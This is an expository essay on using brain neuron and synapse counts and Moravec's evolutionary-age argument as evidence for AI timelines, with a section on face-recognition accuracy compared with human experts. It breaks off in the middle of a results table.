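# Comparing Brain Neuron Counts with Software Size as Evidence for AI Timelines

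## What is being counted in brains and in software

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Nobody can measure the distance to general AI directly, so forecasters have looked for a measurable substitute. Many have turned to the human brain, which already does that work, and two kinds of argument start from it.

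The argument from evolved skills runs as follows.

1. People recognise faces and sort objects with skills that natural selection has refined over many millions of years.
2. The longer selection has worked on a skill, the more machinery lies behind it, and the harder engineers will find it to reproduce.
3. Machines can take over work that depends on such a skill only once they match people at it.
4. Therefore machines will not soon replace people in that work.

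The argument from size has a similar shape.

1. The human brain has a roughly known number of parts, whether neurons or synapses.
2. Software that does what the brain does will need a comparable number of parts, whether lines of code or parameters.
3. Present software falls short by a known factor, and the gap is closing at a known rate.
4. Therefore general AI will arrive at about the time the gap closes.

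Each argument depends most on its second premise, that the age of a skill or the size of a brain is a fair guide to difficulty. This premise needs support, because neither age nor size is the same as difficulty.

The size argument comes in several versions. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the classic one, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each asked when affordable computer hardware would match the brain. Another version compares the brain with software. *Human-level software crossover date*, an April 2001 post to the SL4 mailing list, treats a hundred neurons as equivalent to twenty program instructions. Whether either comparison makes sense depends on what is being counted.

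### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, a spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, whose ends meet other cells at junctions called synapses. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarise the strength of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the past activity of both neurons, and the brain learns largely through such changes.

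For years, textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for the study behind the figure and found none. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she describes an informal 2007 survey of senior neuroscientists. Most of them thought science had settled the number, but none could name an original source for it.

Part of the trouble was that the usual method, counting cells in small samples of thin slices and multiplying up, goes wrong when cell density varies as much as it does in a brain. Herculano-Houzel's alternative, the isotropic fractionator, removes this variation by dissolving the tissue. *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, describes the steps. The researcher cuts the brain into its anatomical regions, dissolves the cell membranes of each piece with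 detergent, and stirs the result into a soup of evenly spread nuclei. One stain marks every nucleus and a second marks only those of neurons. The researcher then counts nuclei under a microscope to find the density of neurons in the soup, and from that the total for the region.

Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) used this technique in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* and estimated that the adult male brain has 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons. Nearly every later comparison between brains and machines takes its "86 billion" from this estimate.

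The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, a critique in the journal *Brain*, Goriely (2024) reconstructed the four counts as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. Their standard deviation is 8.1 billion, which gives a standard error of about 4 billion. With so few brains, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the mean, so the average for men in general could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Goriely ran the same calculation on the only other whole-brain count he could find by this method, from five women aged 71 to 84, and got 61 to 73 billion. The highest of the women's counts is below the lowest of the men's. Differences in brain weight might explain some of this, though among the five women the heavier brains did not have more neurons. Age, sex and undetected differences in laboratory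 procedure could also contribute, but Goriely found no good evidence for any of them. He concluded that we do not know the number of neurons in the human brain.

Two scientists who work on these counts replied in the same journal in 2025. Roberto Lent, who contributed to both studies, defended the figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). He noted that human brains are difficult to obtain and handle after death, and advised caution in using the estimates. According to Darwinian Conservatism, Christopher von Bartheld granted that it would be absurd to say every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, since brains differ, but held that a rough estimate is still worth having.

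Goriely seems to have the better statistical argument, but the dispute matters little for the size argument, because comparisons between brains and software involve factors of thousands and millions. The nine brains had between 62 and 95 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel cites older slice-counting studies for a total above 120 billion, and even those studies stay within a factor of two of the lowest count from the newer method.

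Synapses are harder to count, and the figures are less precise. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, across five young men. This estimate comes from multiplying the density of synapses in samples viewed under an electron microscope by the volume of the neocortex. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, gives 150 trillion from other work in its entry *Number of synapses in cortex*. A second BioNumbers entry gives 360 trillion, with a note that the cited source does not contain the number of synapses per neuron used to calculate the total.

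Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of synapses for the rest of the brain. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, estimates the total by scaling up from the neocortex, which takes up about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy. If synapses are proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex; if they are proportional to energy use, it has about 2.3 times as many. With 140 trillion in the neocortex, the whole brain would have 180 to 320 trillion. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) and Scientific American's *The brain, solved* both use the round figure of 100 trillion, which is lower than the direct count for the neocortex alone and is best read as "a hundred trillion or more".

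### Lines of code, parameters and FLOP/s

Programmers usually measure the size of software in lines of code, for lack of a better measure. A line of code is one line of a program as a programmer writes it. In Python, for example, a program that displays "Hello, world" takes one line. Line counts are a crude measure because one line may add two numbers while another runs thousands of lines that someone else wrote.

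A parameter is a number in a model that is set by training rather than by the programmer. Fitting a straight line to data on house prices and floor areas is training a model with two parameters, the line's slope and its starting height. Artificial neural networks have many more parameters. In the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958, each connection had a weight, and the machine learned by adjusting the weights based on whether its predictions were right.

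The nearest thing in the brain to a parameter is a synapse. People often compare a model's parameter count with the brain's 86 billion neurons instead, which understates the brain by a factor of a thousand or more. Comparing parameters with synapses is also imprecise, because a biological neuron does much more than add up its inputs. Quanta Magazine reports that a modern network needs between five and eight layers of artificial neurons to reach the complexity of one biological neuron.

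A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as 2.5 times 1.2. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second, so the two differ as miles differ from miles per hour. Carlsmith cites the V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performs around 10<sup>14</sup> (a hundred trillion) FLOP/s. He also notes that ResNet-152, a network that labels photographs, needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to label one picture and took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train. At full speed, which real chips seldom reach, a V100 would label the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second and finish the training in a little over a day.

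### Hardware, program length and learned content

These units measure three different things. Some measure hardware, the physical equipment that does the processing. Some measure program length, which is how much someone must write to specify a system before it has learned anything. Others measure learned content, which is what the system has since taken in from experience or data.

| | In a brain | In a computer system |
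|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Neurons | Transistors, FLOP/s |
| Program length | Genome | Lines of code |
| Learned content | Synapse strengths | Parameters |

A traditional program, such as a payroll system, has no learned content, so the lines of code are the whole of the software. In a neural network, most of the software is learned content and only a little is code, as a small invented example shows.

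Suppose a programmer writes 200 lines of Python that build and train a network of ten layers, each with 10,000 artificial neurons. Each neuron takes input from 10,000 others, so each layer has 100 million connections and the whole network has a billion parameters. The program takes up 8,000 bytes at 40 characters a line. The learned parameters take up two billion bytes at two bytes each, which is 250,000 times the size of the program.

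If the programmer changes the layer width from 10,000 to 100,000, the program grows by one character. This increases the number of parameters a hundredfold, to 100 billion, and raises the ratio to about 25 million.

The 200 lines call on libraries of code that other people wrote. Even with a million lines added for those, the program is about 40 million bytes, a fiftieth of the size of the smaller network and a five-thousandth of the larger. The libraries don't need to get longer when the network gets wider. Hardware capacity is a separate measure. A V100 has the same top speed whether it is training a network or idle, and the larger network would need many such chips just to hold it.

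Much confusion comes from the word "software", which can cover both the 200 lines of code and the billion parameters. Carlsmith explicitly uses it for both. He says training "turns computation, data, and other resources into software" that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Someone who says the brain needs an enormous amount of software may be right about learned content but badly wrong about how much code people have to write.

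The 2001 SL4 post allows for part of this. It groups neurons into larger and larger units, up to modules of about four million neurons each, and assumes that the same code repeats within a module, so programmers write it once and the system copies it. Under this scheme, they would need to write about 25,000 units of functionality for a brain of nearly 100 billion neurons.

The table also needs two cautions. The first is that a count of synapses or parameters measures the capacity for learning, not the amount learned. The network in the example has a billion parameters before training, but their values are random. Something similar holds for people. AI Impacts quotes an estimate that a three-year-old has around a quadrillion synapses and an adult only 100 to 500 trillion. The exact figures are doubtful, but the higher count doesn't mean that the three-year-old knows more.

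The second caution is that the rows of the table overlap in the brain. A parameter is a number in a memory chip, and an engineer can copy it to another machine. A synapse is a physical connection, so it is part of the hardware, but its strength also stores part of what the brain has learned. A map of the connections can therefore leave out a lot. Researchers have had the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. Carlsmith reports that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

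### Most neurons are in the cerebellum

Even as a measure of hardware, the total number of neurons has a problem, because most of them are in the cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to coordinate movement. According to BioNumbers, which takes its figures from the 2009 count, the cerebellum makes up 10% of the brain's mass but holds 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the total. The cerebral cortex, which does most of the processing behind language and abstract thought, makes up 82% of the mass and has roughly 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the total.

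Most cerebellar neurons are tiny granule cells with only a handful of synapses each, though the much rarer Purkinje cells have up to 200,000. If all 69 billion cerebellar neurons had five synapses each, they would have about a third of a trillion in total, or some 0.2% of the number in the neocortex. A forecaster who switches from counting neurons to counting synapses therefore goes from measuring mostly the cerebellum to measuring mostly the cortex.

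*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the African elephant brain has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as the human brain. Of these, 251 billion are in the cerebellum, perhaps because of the animal's specialised movement and senses. The remaining 6 billion are well below the number in the human cortex alone. If the total count determined intelligence, elephants should be far cleverer than people, so anyone who wants to avoid that result has to say which neurons count and why.

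The natural fix is to count only the cortex, which cuts the human figure from 86 billion neurons to about 16 billion. That is a bigger change than any at stake in the dispute in *Brain*. The cortical figure is uncertain too. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies with average cortical counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by 100% or more. Counting only the cortex may also leave out relevant neurons in the cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel found that the cortex and the cerebellum gain neurons together across mammal species, and other researchers have taken the matching growth in the size of the two structures as evidence that they work as a pair.

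## The argument that skills with a long evolution are hard to automate

The best-known argument from evolved skills comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist who also forecast when computer hardware would match the brain. It grew out of his work on robot vision. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls finishing a thesis on a seeing robot in 1978 at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The laboratory's founder, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers needed only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Working on vision persuaded Moravec otherwise. Each picture from the robot's camera had a million points, and the computer took seconds to go through every point once. It took minutes to find a few extended patterns and hours to match the views from two eyes, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second.

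Ten years later, in his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec generalized from this experience. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the two main passages in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. In one, Moravec observes that it is comparatively easy to make computers reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. AI researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

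In the other passage, Moravec explains this by evolution. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On those figures, perception has had at least ten thousand times as long to improve as abstract thought. He concluded that reasoning is not very difficult in itself, and that people find it difficult because our species is new to it.

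Moravec used arithmetic as an example. A computer adds two numbers with very few switching operations, while a person doing a sum on paper uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. A brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would do a trillion calculations a second, a million times as many as the early computers. On this view, early computers seemed clever because people compared them with brains at arithmetic, which is one of the things brains do worst.

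In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), the biomedical engineer Loeb argues that the brain's many types of neuron, and the connections between them, result from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and that neuroscientists are only beginning to see how complex they are. He infers that nobody can say how long it will take to build something like human intelligence. Although he thinks this evolved machinery is hard to copy, he expects networks of crude artificial neurons to make whole professions obsolete, so he rejects the idea that machines must copy it before they can take over the work.

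### Autor's version

The economist David Autor reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in his 2014 paper *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. Traditional programming requires someone to write down the steps of a task, but nobody can do this for many tasks, because people do them without knowing the rules they follow. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it in 1966, we know more than we can tell. Autor's examples include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph.

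Autor allowed for two ways around this problem. Engineers can simplify the environment so that the task no longer needs the unstated skill, as when a company lays out a warehouse to suit its robots. They can also use machine learning to infer the rules from examples, though Autor judged its results uneven at the time.

The two versions give the same answer for faces and eggs but different answers for the persuasive paragraph. Writing is about five thousand years old, so it should be easy to automate by Moravec's reasoning, but hard by Autor's because good writers cannot state the rules they follow. Autor's version was more accurate about writing for most of the history of computing. Language models can now write well because they learn from examples, the exception Autor had allowed for.

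### From feeling easy to being hard to build

Discussions of Moravec's paradox often run together three claims:

1. Old skills feel easy to us.
2. Old skills embody a great deal of design.
3. Old skills are hard for engineers to reproduce.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economics paper, cites Moravec only for the point that some tasks that feel easy, such as vision, use a lot of grey matter and computation. That point is hard to dispute, but a feeling of ease is a poor sign that a skill is old or shaped by evolution, because practice also makes skills feel easy. A fluent reader takes in a street sign without trying, even though natural selection has had almost no time to act on reading.

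The step from "evolution put much design into this skill" to "this skill is hard to engineer" is more plausible. Tomasik makes the case well in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, though he doesn't fully commit to it. Thousands of developers work on Microsoft Office, which is far simpler than a mammal's brain, and evolution has fine-tuned the brain's many small parts over an immense number of trials. Engineers would need a very long time to tune all those parts by hand. But the comparison with Office assumes that they would have to, whereas in a neural network people write only a small program and training sets most of the details.

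Economists sometimes take this whole argument as given. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and assumes that some physical tasks are infinitely costly to automate. If the economy cannot do without those tasks, the share of income paid as wages stays fixed even after general AI, instead of falling towards zero. This result follows from the assumption about costs, so it is not evidence that the costs are that high.

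### Elapsed time and the effort of selection

Moravec's figures are lengths of time, and time is at best a rough measure of how much design selection has added. The blogger Scott Alexander observed that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, and that hominids then took only tens of thousands of years to get to nuclear weapons. Tomasik replies that we shouldn't take such timelines at face value, because most selection over those twenty million years acted on traits other than intelligence.

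*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) lists several other ways in which evolution is wasteful. Much of natural selection acts on contests between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck on designs that an engineer could see how to improve. Intelligence uses energy and slows growth, so selection may not favour it even where it helps an animal.

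A defender of Moravec can reply that this objection works better for intelligence than for sight. An animal that sees badly misses food and gets eaten, so selection has probably acted on vision the whole time. This seems right, but once eyes are good enough, much of that selection only weeds out animals with worse ones. A hundred million years of such selection preserves the design without giving engineers anything more to copy.

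### Birds and planes

Even if the design really is elaborate, engineers may not need it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, argues that evolution routinely produces complicated, efficient and mysterious designs, even where a simple and wasteful one would work. His example is flight. Birds flap, soar for long distances without flapping, sense small eddies through their feathers and grow new feathers when they lose old ones. A sceptic in the 1890s could have correctly pointed out that engineers understood little of this, but would have been wrong to conclude that flying machines were far away.

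Kokotajlo suggests that the sceptic should have watched the power of engines relative to their weight. He had data collected on this and found that the first aeroplanes arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on that measure. He thinks insight and experiment determined who flew first but had little effect on which decade it happened in.

This is one case, and Kokotajlo himself calls it weak evidence that AI will follow the same pattern. He also made a mistake that shows how details can be harder than they look. To show how crude a design could be with engines a hundred times as powerful, he sketched an aircraft that relied on a low centre of gravity for stability, which he later admitted doesn't work. Still, his main point seems sound. A defender of the evolutionary argument has to name something the brain does that machines can't, and also show that general AI needs it and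 that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power.

### Training instead of stating rules

Machine learning weakens Autor's version most directly, since a programmer who has examples doesn't need the rules. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reports that its robot learned to turn a sock inside out from about eight hours of data. Nobody had to describe how cloth behaves. The company also wanted the robot to turn an inside-out dress shirt the right way and hang it up, but did not attempt this because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, an obstacle unrelated to unstated knowledge.

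The reply is that machines need examples to learn from. People have put vast amounts of text and photographs online, but hardly anyone has recorded their hand movements while folding laundry. This preserves part of Autor's argument but attributes the difficulty to a shortage of data. If machines are good at prose and bad at laundry because there are more records of prose, then evolutionary age has little to do with the gap, which should shrink as companies collect more recordings.

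Moravec's own essay *Ripples and Puddles* reveals a similar weakness in his version. In it, he considers the view that hardware is already sufficient and only concepts are missing. He finds this plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. Narayanan's history of computer vision fits this. Researchers had largely worked out the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but object recognition improved sharply only around 2012, once they began running neural networks on graphics chips. If perception was hard mainly because it needs a lot of computation, it stopped being hard once computation became cheap. The argument from evolved skills then becomes the argument from size, with a skill's age as a rough clue to how much hardware it needs.

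### What evolution's success shows

Moravec also used evolution to argue that AI is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom quote him from 1976 saying that the evolution of intelligence should give us confidence that we can produce it too "in short order", just as birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible. The two arguments are compatible, because one is about which skills will be automated first and the other is about whether any will be. But anyone who treats a long evolution as a sign of difficulty should also consider what evolution's success implies about feasibility.

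Shulman and Bostrom lay out the optimistic argument in four premises.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They grant the first and last premises, and say the third needs some independent reason for confidence in engineers. Most of their paper is about the second, which faces a problem called an observer selection effect. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Everyone who wonders about it will still live on a planet where it evolved, so they will see the same success in their own past as they would if intelligence were common.

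How much this matters depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers haven't settled. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading views with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of all the observers there are. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms; after tails, only 1% are. The probability of heads is therefore

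(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Before you look at the room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning the room number cancels this out exactly, so you end at 50%.

Applied to evolution, self-indication means that your existence favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily over the hypothesis that its odds are one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>. That outweighs any evidence a biologist could find. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from almost no observation. With self-sampling alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence either way, so one has to look at things that evolved but were not required for our existence.

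The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use independently of us. Crows and elephants, whose lineages split from ours about 300 and 100 million years ago respectively, also became clever independently. So getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal does not seem to have taken extraordinary luck.

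Eyes have also evolved in many separate lineages, which counts against the idea that sight was especially hard to evolve. But all eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share some control genes, and these were already present in the common ancestor, so the difficult part may have happened once, before the lineages split.

The paper also makes a more direct argument against inferring difficulty from elapsed time, using an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear about it only if they succeed. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In a successful run, the times might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks take noticeably less time than the others, but the three hard ones take similar times. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take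 about a quarter of an hour in the runs you heard about.

If evolution had to complete some very unlikely steps before observers could exist, the time each step took is almost no evidence of how unlikely it was. This applies only to steps that observers required, and nobody knows whether good eyesight was one of them. The same model gives some support to Moravec's view of reasoning. It implies that at most one such step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, so the changes that turned an ape brain into a human one probably did not require a series of very unlikely steps.

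### Whether anyone has tested the paradox

All this assumes that the pattern Moravec described is real, but its defenders don't agree on what the pattern is. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, claims only that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI. He contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with outlining every cat in a photograph, which they couldn't do as well as people until the 2010s. The popular version is much stronger: what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

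Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology, objects that nobody has tested the strong version on a fair sample of tasks. Nobody discusses tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and few serious researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or deciphering lost scripts. The tasks that get attention are therefore the ones on which people and machines differ.

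Leaving out uninteresting tasks can make Moravec's paradox look stronger than it is. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Across all 400, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. If we leave out the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, because they seem dull, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, and the paradox appears to hold without exception.

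Several studies from 2026 come closer to a test, and most found the opposite of the strong version.

- *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared AI models with children on six cognitive tasks. The tasks that were harder for people were generally harder for models too, and more so for the better models. The main exceptions were vocabulary, where models did very well, and mental rotation, where they did very badly.
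- *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. Of the tasks rated hard for people, 76% were hard for the agents, against 57% of the medium tasks and 44% of the easy ones. The easy tasks that defeated agents often needed close timing between seeing and acting.
- *CogToM* (2026) tested whether models can work out what other people know, want and perceive. Models did well on most of the tasks where human experts agreed with each other, but on some where experts agreed more than 90% of the time, average accuracy fell to between 30% and 80%. Tasks about what someone can perceive were at the bottom.

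*Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) shows that the choice of tasks can determine whether a study finds the paradox. It measured difficulty by how long people spent on a puzzle and how much text models generated while reasoning about it. Within a family of puzzles, people and models tended to struggle with the same ones. Across all 100 puzzles, however, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. This was largely because arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for models, while mazes were the hardest for models and easier than average for people. A study without those two families might well have found no paradox.

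The exceptions in these studies do somewhat support Moravec's argument, since rotation, mazes and quick reactions all draw on spatial and perceptual skills. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a larger gap between people and models on 17 visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96%, and the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, scored 11%. This is good evidence that some perception was still hard for machines in mid-2026, but weaker evidence for a general rule, because the test contains only tasks of that kind.

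None of these studies measured evolutionary age, though *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) proposes estimating it from how much people differ in a skill. The reasoning is that long selection should have made nearly everyone good at an old skill, while ability at a new one still varies widely. But schooling and practice also reduce differences between people. For example, most adults tie their shoelaces about equally well, although they did not evolve to do it.

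The paradox has also changed over time. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) defends an updated version in which AI passes medical licensing exams and writes software, while the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner. It gives Moravec's original examples as walking, catching a ball and recognising a face across a room. Its updated examples are real-time sensing, control and physical interaction, with face recognition no longer included. If the list drops each skill once machines learn it, the paradox cannot be used to predict which skill they will learn next.

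### What the argument predicts

The following cases are a fairer test of the argument, because its supporters made their predictions before the results were known. If evolutionary age is a good guide, machines should have matched people at recognising faces and sorting objects long after they mastered chess and algebra. They should also have matched people at sorting objects later than at recognising faces, since animals could tell food from danger long before primates could recognise each other's faces. Autor's version does not predict this order. It implies that hand-written programs should have failed at both skills for decades, and that machines should then have learned both quickly once researchers had enough labelled pictures. If computing power was the main obstacle, machines should have acquired both skills at about the time enough of it became affordable.

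Radiology and driving are harder to place. X-ray images and cars are little more than a century old, but reading X-rays and steering cars rely on vision, which began evolving hundreds of millions of years ago. Judged by the age of vision, radiologists and drivers should keep their jobs for a long time, but judged by the age of the task, they should have been among the first to lose them. Moravec's argument includes no rule for choosing between the two ages, so someone who chooses after seeing what happened to those jobs can make it fit either outcome.

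## Face recognition

Face recognition is a good first case because people often cite it as an example of Moravec's paradox, and researchers have tested machines against human experts on the same photographs. The argument depends on face recognition being an evolutionarily old skill. The evidence that noticing a face is an old skill is strong, but the evidence is much weaker for telling whose face it is.

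### How far the skill has evolved

Newborns turn towards anything with the rough layout of a face, such as two blobs above a third. Behrmann and Avidan's *Face perception* reviews evidence that this preference may begin before birth. When researchers projected patterns of light through the wall of the uterus in the last third of pregnancy, fetuses turned their heads towards the face-like ones. A newborn's cortex is immature, so structures beneath it probably drive the preference. Land tortoises have the same preference, although they live alone and get no parental care.

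Telling faces apart takes more neural circuitry. Adults have a region on the underside of the brain, the fusiform face area, that responds more strongly to faces than to other things. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes models fitted to activity in several visual areas, and the model of the fusiform face area was the best at identifying individual faces. Macaque monkeys have a network of face patches, and Behrmann and Avidan report that one of these contributes causally to face detection. If humans and macaques inherited the system from a common ancestor, it is at least 25 million years old, but the two species could also have developed similar patches separately.

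Much of the comparative evidence concerns holistic processing, or seeing a face as a whole, including the distances between its features. The usual test is to turn pictures upside down, which makes most things harder for people to recognise, but affects faces the most. *The evolution of holistic processing of faces* (2013), a review of the animal studies, cites good evidence of this effect in chimpanzees and mixed evidence in monkeys. Pigeons recognised upside-down primate faces as well as upright ones, while a spider monkey and human volunteers did worse on the upside-down ones in nearly the same test. A later meta-analysis, cited by Behrmann and Avidan, found only a small and statistically insignificant effect across non-human primates.

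Some of the more surprising animal results are weak. In one experiment, honeybees seemed to learn human faces and to have trouble when the faces were inverted. The 2013 review points out that the experimenters rewarded the bees for approaching a single photograph of each person, so the bees could have used a shadow or a difference in brightness instead of the face. It concludes that nobody can yet say when holistic processing arose. This is a problem for an argument based on evolutionary age, which needs at least a rough date. Behrmann and Avidan also found that the complexity of a species' face perception does not follow its place on the evolutionary scale; some paper wasps, for example, tell each other's faces apart.

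Psychologists also disagree about whether holistic processing is an adaptation for faces. Some think people have an evolved module for it. Others think it is a general skill at telling similar things apart, which people show most with faces because they get so much practice with them. According to the 2013 review, the importance of practice doesn't rule out an adaptation, because any mechanism for recognising individuals has to learn who they are, and an evolved mechanism could depend on every child seeing plenty of faces.

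Face recognition ability is also heritable, independently of IQ, which supports the idea of a separate evolved mechanism. But if the skill mattered greatly for survival, selection should have removed most of the inherited differences. According to the review, mate choice may have preserved them. These differences also complicate the last section's proposal to estimate a skill's age from how little people vary in it, because face recognition would then look fairly young.

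### How a machine compares two faces

A modern system takes five steps to decide whether two photographs show the same person.

1. It finds the face in each photograph and draws a box around it.
2. It aligns the faces, usually by locating points such as the corners of the eyes and then rotating and scaling the picture so that these points fall in standard positions.
3. A neural network turns each aligned face into a vector, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.
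4. The system compares the two vectors and computes a similarity score, which is high when the vectors are close together.
5. If the score is above a threshold, the system declares a match.

The learning happens in the third step, for which developers train the network on photographs labelled with people's identities, often millions of them covering thousands of people. Training adjusts the parameters until pictures of the same person produce nearby vectors and pictures of different people produce distant ones. Developers don't have to specify what the individual numbers mean, and the trained network can compare people who were not in the training photographs.

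In an invented example with vectors of only two numbers, photograph A gives (0.6, 0.8), B gives (0.8, 0.6) and C gives (−0.6, 0.8). One common way to score a pair is to multiply the corresponding numbers and add the results. A and B score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while A and C score −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28. With a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts A and B as the same person and rejects A and C.

The system can make two kinds of error. It makes a false match when it decides that photographs of two different people show the same person, and a false non-match when it decides that two photographs of one person show different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so the rate of one error means little without the rate of the other. The system's owner picks the threshold. A bank may set it high and turn away a few genuine customers, while a theme park may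 set it lower and let in a few impostors.

Searching a database for a face is harder than comparing two photographs, because every extra face adds another chance of a false match. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 12 million people would return about 12 false matches if each comparison carried the same independent risk.

### DeepFace and the 2018 comparison with experts

In 2014 researchers at Facebook published DeepFace, a nine-layer network trained on about four million photographs of some 4,000 people. They tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs, mostly of public figures. DeepFace correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person in 97.35% of pairs. People scored 97.53% when they saw only closely cropped faces and about 99% when they saw the whole photographs, including hair and background.

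The people in that comparison were not experts, and most of the pairs were fairly easy. Phillips, Yates and colleagues ran a much harder test in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018). They started with 9,307 photographs of 507 people and selected 20 pairs that earlier algorithms, human volunteers or both had misjudged. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people.

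Five groups took the test. Forensic examiners compare faces for use in court, and reviewers do faster comparisons that produce leads for the police. Super-recognisers are people with unusual natural ability and no formal training. Fingerprint examiners and students served as controls. The students did the test in one sitting, while everyone else had three months. The forensic examiners and reviewers could use their laboratory tools. Each person rated every pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The four algorithms gave similarity scores for the same pairs, and none had been trained on photographs from the collection.

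The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a random same-person pair gets a higher score than a random different-person pair, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

| Group or algorithm | Number tested | Accuracy (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Forensic reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
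| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| 2015 algorithm | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2016 algorithm | 1 | 0.76 |
| First 2017 algorithm | 1 | 0.85 |
| Second 2017 algorithm | 1 | 0.96 |

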